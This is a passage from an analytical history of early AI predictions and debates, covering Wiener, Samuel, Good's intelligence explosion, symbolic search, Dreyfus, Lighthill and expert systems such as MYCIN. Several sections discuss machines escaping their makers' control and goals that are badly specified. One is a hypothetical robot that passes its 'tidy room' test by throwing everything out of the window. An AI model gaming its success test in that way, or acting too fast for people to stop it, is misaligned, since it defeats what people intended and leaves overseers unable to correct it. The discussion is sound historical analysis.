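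But most problems provide no way to find out which half of the possibilities contains the answer. A thief may have to try all ten billion combinations of a ten-dial lock, but needs at most 100 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit. Ashby knew this, and wrote that fast selection depends on whether the parts of a problem can be settled separately. He thought problems that can be split this way were extremely common. He may have been right in general, but the hard problems that people would most want to give an intelligence amplifier may not split so easily. Generating possibilities and selecting among them doesn't require the homeostat or any other device of the 1950s. How much intelligence this method can produce depends on the problem and on having a reliable way to recognize a good answer.

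### Wiener's warning

By 1959 Wiener was thinking about a new kind of machine, the learning program, and his main example was Arthur Samuel's checkers player. Such a program scores each possible move by adding up features of the position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, each multiplied by a weight. Simpler programs never changed their weights, but a learning program reviewed earlier play and adjusted them to fit what had led to wins. Samuel, who worked at IBM, reported that his program needed only 8 or 10 hours of play to learn to play better than he did. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not the weights.

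In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) took this as evidence against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that learning programs had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers, and that machines that exceed their designers' limitations may be both effective and dangerous.

Part of the danger was speed. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task. He used the theory of feedback to explain why an off switch isn't enough. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand up, because they can't sense what position their bodies are in. In the same way, people who have the power to stop a machine may not find out in time that they should. Ashby's thermostat has much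 the same limitation, since it detects a problem only through its effects.

Wiener also warned that people might give machines the wrong purpose. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might choose a policy that wins on points and destroys the country. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. He concluded that anyone who uses a fast machine they can't easily interfere with should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Alignment researchers later developed this into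 a family of arguments about badly specified goals.

Neither part depends on game-playing programs. The bottle factory doesn't need to learn anything. It only has to act faster than its owner notices, in a way that is hard to undo. Wiener had also made the point about purpose before Samuel's program could learn. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* quotes a draft he wrote for the New York Times in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask for and not what they ought to ask for. The checkers program did add to the argument by showing that a machine can reach its goal by a route its programmer didn't foresee, which makes mistakes in the goal harder to catch beforehand. The speed argument doesn't apply to a machine that waits for approval before each step, or to one whose actions people can easily reverse.

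Wiener had another argument that I would separate from these, about slavery.

Norbert Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. His argument relies on human slaves having wishes of their own. A Greek philosopher had his before he was enslaved, but neither a thermostat nor a checkers program gives any reason to think that machines develop wishes as they become more capable.

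### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* in September 1960. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote. It has no will, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic is real or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

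Samuel was right that his program had no desire to win. Its instructions and its experience of the game determined what it did. Samuel "put in" a procedure for finding good weights, and in that sense everything the program did came from him, but he did not put in the weights themselves, because he didn't know them. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, similarly wrote that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program. That is true, but as Turing had pointed out, people don't automatically know the consequences of what they know.

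Samuel's denial that machines have a will also doesn't answer Wiener's main warning. The bottle factory keeps making bottles because it has no will. If the programmer's stated intention is wrong, the subsidiary intentions derived from it will probably be wrong too. Samuel's reply works much better against the comparison with slaves, which does seem to depend on the machine having wishes of its own.

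Wiener had once agreed with Samuel on this question. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) comments on a paper Wiener wrote in 1952 and quotes him as saying that the dangers of machines were only those of human stupidity in material form, not those of "an independent will". According to Samuel, Wiener was complacent partly because he thought computers would always be severely limited by their "spatial inferiority" to the brain. That claim depended on the technology of the time, and by 1981 engineers expected to fit a million circuit elements on a square centimetre of chip. Samuel also judged that Wiener's later fears had been largely unjustified. That seems fair for the computers that existed by then, but few of them acted quickly on important matters without a person in between, so they were a weak test of Wiener's warnings.

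The checkers program's reputation also outgrew its achievements. The program beat a human player, Robert Nealey, in a much-publicized game in 1962. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes how people got the false impression that checkers was "solved", and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

### The perceptron in the newspapers

According to The Conversation, the New York Times cited the US Navy in 1958 as saying that Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron would lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

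The device sorted images into two categories. In the Mark I version, light sensors sent signals through random wiring to an association unit. The machine weighted the resulting signals to choose a category and adjusted the weights when it chose wrongly, so it could learn a distinction without anyone writing a rule for it.

None of the six abilities in the newspaper follows from sorting pictures into two groups, which has some connection with seeing but almost none with walking or reproducing. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert also proved in a 1969 book that the perceptron's single layer of weights prevented it from making some simple distinctions.

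However, the Navy's claim was about machines that the perceptron would lead to, so the device's own limits don't refute it. Modern neural networks have many more layers and do recognize images, write and talk. Learning by adjusting weights turned out to work far beyond the original device. Still, someone who believed the claim in 1958 would have been partly right for poor reasons, because nobody had yet shown how to train the layers those abilities would need. The networks' success at writing also doesn't show whether the prediction of consciousness was right.

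### Good's intelligence explosion

The perceptron also interested the British mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good. In June 1959 he gave a lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, in which he guessed when somebody would build a really useful artificial brain. He expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one.

His best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper of 1965 based on talks from 1962 and 1963. It goes as follows:

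1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also said that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". By 1970 he was stressing the dangers as well as the promise, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) he suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

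The first half of step 3 follows almost directly from the definition, since a machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity is better at designing machines. But the explosion also requires each new machine to be enough of an improvement to keep the process going. If every generation is 50 percent better at design than the last, the tenth will be about 58 times as good as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 50 percent to 25 percent to 12.5 percent, the machines will never be even two and a half times as good. Building and testing each generation also takes time and money, and smarter machines may not reduce either very much. Good's argument doesn't settle which of these patterns to expect, so "unquestionably" was too strong.

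The argument doesn't mention neurons or any other technology, but most of the paper is about the brain. Good's section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four pages, while the section on cell assemblies takes up twenty. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that neurons that are repeatedly active together strengthen their connections until they form an assembly, which tends to switch on as a whole and can represent an idea. Good modified this into a "subassembly" theory, with smaller groups inside the assemblies, and used it to explain meaning and recall.

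From this he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He also thought it would have to be "ultraparallel", doing an enormous number of operations at once. A computer's parts might work a million times faster than the brain's, but Good calculated that this speed probably wouldn't be enough without parallel operation. He didn't extend these claims to later machines, because ultraintelligent machines would design them, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Large neural networks on highly parallel chips did become the leading approach to AI, though they learn by backpropagation rather than Hebb's rule. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the subassembly theory.

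His dates were another matter. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original texts and found four forecasts:

| Stated in | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | An explosion in science led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not by the end of the century |
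| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years |

Good's 1959 forecast applied only if the artificial brain came within 100 years, which he considered likely. The four forecasts don't all describe the same event, so the changes between them are only a rough guide to how his opinion changed. Even so, the expected date was 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970. By 2004, the end of his last range, nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine.

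In 1962 Good wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts (checkers) at all. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a small percentage on top of that would be enough for a baby Newton. People could then educate it and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He put the cost at around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He saw that a machine could be good at a board game while lacking something a lizard has, and he didn't simply project Samuel's program forwards. But he had no lizard-level machine from which to estimate the cost or the time, and he called the date a guess.

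The missed dates are evidence against Good's estimate of how hard the first machine would be to build. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen after somebody built it, because that part of his argument is conditional and contains no date.

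## What did symbolic AI lead people to expect?

While Good was writing about artificial neurons, most people in the new field of AI were writing programs that manipulated symbols to prove theorems and play board games, which people had long regarded as signs of high intelligence. Many of the programmers concluded that similar methods would reproduce the rest of intelligence, though some critics concluded from the same programs that much of it could never be reproduced this way, at least on a digital computer.

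### Symbols and search

To state a problem, wrote Newell and Simon in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), is to specify a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces possible ones. A program could solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 15 by trying one number after another until one passes the test, but nobody would call that intelligent. A better generator compares the equation with the form it should end up in, "x = some number", and removes the differences:

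1. There is an unwanted 2x on the right. Subtract it from both sides to get 3x + 3 = 15.
2. There is an unwanted 3 on the left. Subtract it to get 3x = 12.
3. There is an unwanted multiplier. Divide by 3 to get x = 4.

Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis, and their General Problem Solver of about 1957 used it on logic problems and puzzles. The algebra example is unusually easy because every step leads towards the answer. In most problems the program has several options at each step, and with B options, a search D steps deep has to cover B^D possibilities. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to decide which to examine, and it sometimes misses the best one.

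Newell and Simon also proposed a general law, the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols (physical patterns, such as the contents of a memory cell) and creates, changes and deletes expressions made from them. An expression can refer to an object, or to a process that the machine can then carry out. According to the hypothesis, such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence would turn out to be a physical symbol system, and that people could organize any large enough system of this kind to be generally intelligent.

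They presented this as an empirical claim that might be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was the programs that AI researchers had built. They supported necessity by citing psychologists' success in modelling human problem-solving and the lack of any rival theory as specific as a program. The lack of rivals is weak evidence, because someone might still think of one.

An ordinary digital computer is already close to being a physical symbol system. So if any program on such a computer has general intelligence, the sufficiency half of the hypothesis is true, even if the program is a neural network. The necessity half is harder to defend, because a trained network consists mostly of weights, and a single weight usually doesn't refer to anything. One could defend it by saying that the network as a whole still behaves like a symbol system, but that would make the hypothesis much less informative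 than Newell and Simon intended, since they called it a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent machines.

They openly traced the idea to the computer: "We have been led by the evolution of the computer itself." In the programming languages they helped to invent, one memory cell could hold the address of another, which gave them a clear physical example of a symbol that refers to something. They also defended Simon's old assumption that problem solvers do one thing at a time, as computers then did, arguing that it is a fair approximation for any system with limited resources.

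### Why chess looked like the core of intelligence

Chess suited these methods very well. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained why in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the first published article on the subject. The rules and the goal are exact, the game is neither trivial nor too difficult, and its separate squares and moves fit a digital computer. People also generally agreed that good chess requires thought, so if a machine played well, they would have to accept that machines can think or narrow what they meant by "thinking".

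Simon went further, saying that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in Ensmenger's 2011 paper, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*). Drosophila is the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. The Computer History Museum traces this attitude to a Western tradition that ranked logic and mathematics above physical and social skills. There was already evidence against it, as Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck later remarked in a passage Muehlhauser quotes: some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and some brilliant people play mediocre chess.

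Shannon's program would score a position by adding up the pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus smaller terms for factors such as mobility. It would then look ahead using a method called minimax, which assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply. If White has three possible moves, and the positions after Black's best replies score +1, −7 and −6 for White, White should choose the first move.

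The number of positions grows very quickly. With about 35 legal moves in each position, and counting each player's turn as a half-move, the totals are:

| Half-moves ahead | Lines of play |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 |
| 4 | 1.5 million |
| 6 | 1.8 billion |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion |

A computer that examined a million lines of play a second would need about 87 years to look ten half-moves ahead in chess. Shannon estimated that a whole game has 10¹²⁰ possible lines.

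One way to reduce the work is to examine only the most promising moves. With three moves per position, ten half-moves produce 59,049 lines, but the winning move may not be among them. Another way, alpha-beta pruning, skips lines but gives the same result as a full search. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining a second move. If it finds one reply that wins White's queen, it can reject the second move without examining any other replies. In the best case, where the program always tries the strongest moves first, it needs about 105 million lines for ten half-moves, which takes less than two minutes at a million lines a second.

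In 1976, Newell and Simon thought brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess, though they admitted that nothing in theory ruled it out. They noted that grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, and expected master-level play to require about 50,000 stored patterns. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which relied heavily on fast search, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

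Kasparov had started from a similar assumption to the optimists but reached the opposite conclusion. In 1989 he said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, and that this was impossible. Deep Blue could do neither. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, complained that chess programs replaced understanding with large amounts of computation. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a passage in which he compared computer chess researchers to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

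### Simon's and Minsky's predictions

In 1957 Simon gave a talk, written with Newell, to a society of operations researchers. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and a computer would write music that critics considered aesthetically valuable. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions with much of the talk.

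Simon's evidence was a small group of programs. One, the Logic Theorist, found proofs in logic, another learned to distinguish the letters O and A, a third designed small electric motors, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint. He warned that successful examples were "still very few", but he thought they showed that computers could handle ill-structured problems, which may have a vague goal or no known method of solution. Most of an executive's important decisions are of this kind. However, nearly all of Simon's examples had a clear goal. The Logic Theorist had no known procedure for finding a proof quickly, but it could check whether it had found one, while an executive drafting a sick-leave policy has no such test.

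The first three predictions had not come true by 1967, and a computer took 40 years to beat the world chess champion in a match. The prediction about psychology came closest. By 1976 Newell and Simon could call information processing the leading point of view in cognitive psychology, although that claim is weaker than the original prediction. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the talk. *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* offered "Never make negative predictions" as a Principle of Optimism for people who want to predict the future.

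When a philosopher asked Simon by email in 1998 for the source of the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. His assessment is defensible for the general direction of computing, but not for the ten-year deadline.

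Writers on AI also often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". They usually leave out that he was discussing which jobs people would still have in 1980, using the economic idea of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can do 100 times as much bookkeeping as a person but only twice as much digging. If machines are scarce, they should do the bookkeeping and people should do the digging, even though machines are better at both. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage where the surroundings are physically rough, as in some manual work and the operation of earth-moving equipment. He also mentioned some nonroutine problem-solving and services that depend on meeting face to face.

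Muehlhauser takes this passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting human-level AI. The passage only partly defends him, since people can have a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything. Simon was wrong about what machines could do by 1980, but right about which work would be hardest to automate. In 1976 he and Newell reported that several programs played games as well as competent amateurs, while none came near human level at recognizing scenes, understanding speech or moving around in real space.

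Marvin Minsky was similarly optimistic. "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," he said in 1961. He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he dropped the "may" and wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that prediction failed in the 1990s.

Minsky thought that much of what was missing was programming. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might still be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who was more sceptical, asked how long he would have to wait for the optimists' predictions to come true. McCarthy told Pierce that his picture was "static" and "based on computers as they are today". This is a good reply to someone who claims that computers will never do something,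 but it is less effective against Pierce, who said he didn't know what would happen.

### The quotation in *Life*

The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky comes from Brad Darrach's November 1970 article in *Life* magazine. Darrach quoted him as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself and reach genius level in a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable".

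Muehlhauser collected several reasons not to trust this. According to one history of the field, Minsky vehemently denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print, and sent a letter denouncing the article. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that Darrach described robot demonstrations he had never seen. The article also has errors that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled Shakey, the name of the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

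Minsky may have said something similar and regretted it. His published prediction of 1967 is much better evidence of what he thought. It was also bold, but its timescale was a generation rather than three to eight years.

### Shannon, Dreyfus and Lighthill

Shannon's comments at the 1961 panel were among the most careful of the period. He said people disagreed partly because they didn't distinguish between computers in practical use, experimental computers and the future computers they imagined. He noted that existing computers did one small operation at a time and could fail because of one wrong connection, while brains had many neurons active at once and kept working when some failed. He concluded that efficient pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". In such a computer, groups of components would share a function and no single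 component would have a simple job.

Shannon was right about the organization, since modern neural networks do tend to spread functions over many units. He was less right that it might need a new type of computer, because these networks run on digital chips, though highly parallel ones. He was also right, in 1963, not to expect spectacular results from simulated neurons within a decade or two.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was much harsher. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared what researchers had said about their programs with what the programs could do. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. W. Ross Ashby had praised a program for finding a proof in geometry that the greatest mathematicians had missed for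 2,000 years, but Pappus had published the proof in about AD 300. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, released Dreyfus's report over the objections of Newell and Simon, according to Brey (2001).

Dreyfus saw researchers in each area succeed quickly at simple tasks, assume that hard tasks differed only in degree, and then get stuck. He wrote that by their standard of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be on the way to the moon.

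Dreyfus also had an explanation. A chess player whom Simon had recorded began by saying that he noticed an undefended rook, and only then started to work through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that the player's awareness of the whole board, mostly at the edge of his attention, had drawn him to the right area without his checking every piece in turn. Programs of the 1960s had nothing like this awareness, which is a large part of playing well. Newell and Simon's estimate of 50,000 patterns, eleven years later, partly supports Dreyfus because it explains expert play by recognition as well as search. However, they thought a program could store the patterns, while Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write them all down.

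His other main example was betting on horses. A horse's age, jockey and past results usually matter most, but any number of other facts might decide the race, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that examined every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that ignored most of them would sometimes miss the fact that mattered. This is a strong objection to programs that take facts from a list and examine them one at a time.

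Dreyfus often stated his conclusion about "digital computers" in general. He wrote that they could not handle such information, and that major progress on the harder tasks would need "computers of an entirely different sort". Muehlhauser reads "digital computer" here as shorthand for a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. That reading fits most of Dreyfus's evidence, but not everything he wrote. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer with enough time and memory could in principle simulate any physical process, including those in a brain, but he dismissed this as impractical because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long.

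Dreyfus's argument against explicit rules doesn't rule out neural networks, which a digital computer can run and which can respond to a whole pattern at once, without a written list of features or a simulation of the brain's chemistry. He went from "programs that work by explicit rules can't do this" to "digital computers can't do this", which follows only if digital computers must use explicit rules about such tasks to be useful for them.

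Dreyfus also made some predictions that failed. Because a chess program can't examine every line, he wrote, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". A program with a limited search may miss winning moves, but human opponents miss them too, and the program only has to miss fewer. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to a chess program from MIT. He also doubted that a digital computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Seymour Papert ridiculed this claim in his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. The claim did depend on the speed of computers at the time, and engineers had built ping-pong robots by the end of the 1980s.

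The British applied mathematician James Lighthill had more influence on funding. In his review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, published in 1973, he approved of automating particular tasks and of using computers to study the nervous system, but was disappointed by the work between them, on robots and general problem-solving. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities that makes chess hard to search. If a program has to consider every subset of a group of objects, for example, ten objects give about a thousand subsets and twenty give about a million. Methods that worked in a small demonstration therefore failed on realistic problems.

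Lighthill was right about many of the programs he reviewed, and researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion. Newell and Simon described averting it as the task of intelligence. But B^D measures the work of examining everything, and other methods may need far less, as alpha-beta pruning does. The explosion was therefore a good argument against searching without much knowledge of the subject, but a poor one for Lighthill's broader view, stated in a televised debate, that the general-purpose robot was a "mirage". According to a textbook cited by Muehlhauser, Lighthill's report formed the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities.

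### What Minsky and Papert proved

Neural networks had a separate setback in 1969, when Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* proved that a single layer of adjustable weights can't compute some functions. The simplest example is exclusive-or, the rule "one or the other, but not both".

Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and otherwise outputs 0. To compute exclusive-or, it must satisfy four inequalities:

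1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. By the first inequality, −b is at least 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than 0, which contradicts the fourth. Therefore no choice of weights will work, even with a faster computer or more training.

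A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect whether at least one input is on (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0), and another whether both are on (x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0). The output unit subtracts the second result from the first and fires if the difference is above 0.5.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron had a layer of fixed association units before the adjustable weights, so it could compute exclusive-or if one of those units happened to respond to both inputs together. Minsky and Papert's more general theorems were about how much of the picture such units must cover. To tell whether the number of black squares is odd, for example, at least one unit must connect to every square, which makes the approach impractical for large pictures.

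These theorems are still true. The wider pessimism came from what people concluded about networks with several adjustable layers, which the theorems didn't cover. Minsky and Papert contributed to it by writing that they expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile", though they presented this as an intuitive judgement that researchers should test. Their judgement was reasonable in 1969, when nobody had a good way to train the earlier layers, but backpropagation later proved it wrong. In the meantime, funding for neural-network research dwindled to almost nothing, according to the textbook Muehlhauser cites, although other histories put less weight on Minsky and Papert's book.

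### Literal obedience and human judgement

Symbolic programs made it easiest to imagine the danger of a machine doing exactly what someone had written, even if the instructions were wrong. In July 1962 a safety officer had to destroy NASA's Mariner 1 spacecraft about five minutes after launch, partly because someone had left one symbol out of the guidance instructions. The computer had no way to tell that nobody wanted the result.

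Search makes this problem worse, because the programmer writes a test for success and leaves the steps to the program. If a household robot's test for a tidy room is that nothing is on the floor, throwing everything out of the window passes. The programmer could add a rule against that, but would have to think of it first, and the list of such rules is as open-ended as Dreyfus's list of facts about a horse race.

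In any machine that works towards a specified goal, symbolic or not, the test can differ from the intention, as in Wiener's bottle factory. But the assumption that a machine will know almost nothing about what people usually mean isn't true of every such machine. It was true of symbolic programs because nobody had managed to write down that much everyday knowledge.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried more about people. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what a user typed and turning the user's sentences into questions. The program understood nothing, but his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Some psychiatrists suggested that a similar system could treat several hundred patients an hour.

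Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give certain tasks to computers even if computers can do them. He wrote that calculation follows rules, while judgement draws on a human life, including having a body and having been a child. He thought it was obscene even to ask, as McCarthy had, what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. He also feared that computers would help people avoid responsibility. He recalled that during the secret bombing of Cambodia, officers had arranged for the Pentagon's computers to turn true reports of air strikes into false ones, and that an admiral afterwards complained of having become a slave to the machines.

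Weizenbaum mixes two arguments. The first is that a computer can't understand people well enough to judge them, and ELIZA is poor evidence for that because it was a simple program. The second is that a person owes certain decisions to other people and has to answer for them. Better programs can't refute this second argument, because it doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. But if a computer's sentences were demonstrably fairer than a judge's, a defendant might reasonably prefer the computer, which is a difficult case for Weizenbaum.

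## What did expert systems lead people to expect?

By the 1970s researchers knew that a program had to narrow its search to solve a realistic problem. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues narrowed it with facts and rules of thumb from specialists. Their programs worked well enough for large companies to copy the method, and many researchers concluded that intelligence depends mainly on how much a system knows.

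### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN, the Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, stored its medical knowledge in rules like this simplified one:

IF the organism is rod-shaped, is gram-negative (a standard violet dye washes out of it), and grows without oxygen, THEN there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*.

The program worked backwards from possible conclusions. To find out whether the organism was *Bacteroides*, it looked up every rule with that conclusion and checked the conditions. If another rule could establish a condition, the program checked that rule's conditions too. Otherwise it prompted the doctor for the information.

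Suppose a second rule also points to *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.5. MYCIN combined the two like this:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The first rule leaves the total 0.4 short of complete certainty, and the second closes half of that gap, bringing the total to 0.8. A third rule of strength 0.5 would raise it to 0.9. If a rule's conditions had a certainty of only 0.5, the program halved the rule's strength, so 0.6 became 0.3.

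Specialists chose these strengths by judgement, and Communications of the ACM calls the rules behind such confidence estimates arbitrary. The formula also treats every rule as separate evidence. If two findings almost always occur together, the second adds almost nothing to the first, but MYCIN would still raise its confidence estimate from 0.6 to 0.8. Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, collected in a 1988 book, gave researchers a way to represent such connections using ordinary probability.

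### Two successes

Despite this arithmetic, MYCIN did well in a careful test. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a physician who didn't know how the program worked. For each case, MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student recommended a treatment from the same written summary. The tenth recommendation was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. An earlier study without this precaution had been hard to interpret.

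| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The five Stanford faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent. A score of 65 percent may look low because the evaluators often disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

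MYCIN received only two more favourable ratings than the best specialist, so the result shows that it was about as good as the specialists, not that it was better. Ten cases is also a small sample. The program also had an advantage that the scores don't reflect, since people had already examined the patients, decided what was worth recording and written it down.

The best-known commercial success was R1, which configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. It worked forwards, starting with the customer's order and applying whichever rules fitted until the order was complete. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont used 100 expert systems, which together saved about $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 each. Configuring computers suited the method well because the parts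 came from a catalogue and engineers could state how they fitted together.

### Knowledge as the main ingredient

Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford student, drew a general claim from these successes. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) proposed the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a system performs well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They thought that 50 to 1,000 rules would be enough to match a typical practitioner at many useful tasks, and that about as many again would go much of the way to matching an expert.

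Some of their best evidence came from Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Facts about how atoms bond reduced this to 14,715,814. Rules for reading a mass spectrum and some basic chemistry left about 1.07 million, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left one. This is an impressive example of how much knowledge can narrow a search, but the last step also gave the program new data about the molecule, so the rules alone don't explain the result.

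Lenat and Feigenbaum went further with their "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis, which holds that intelligence needs no sophisticated, undiscovered method of reasoning. MYCIN and R1 reasoned in very simple ways, and a strategy for solving problems is itself knowledge that people can add to the system.

The number of successful expert systems made the claim look stronger than it was. Builders chose tasks that specialists could explain in rules, so a thousand successes at such tasks give little information about tasks that specialists couldn't explain that way. Lenat and Feigenbaum recognized part of this problem and listed perception and movement among the tasks where their principle might not apply.

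### The Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. These were meant to combine large stores of knowledge with hardware designed for logical inference. Early plans called for machines that could make between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, and for a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90 percent accuracy. The United States responded with a research consortium called MCC, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

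By 1992, when the main project ended, its engineers had built parallel computers that ran logic programs at roughly the lower end of the planned speed range, but they had not built the translator. The project did best on speed, which engineers could improve with better hardware. Fast inference was of limited use for translation without the everyday knowledge that a translator needs, which nobody had managed to write down. The machines had little commercial success, partly because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper.

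### Brittleness

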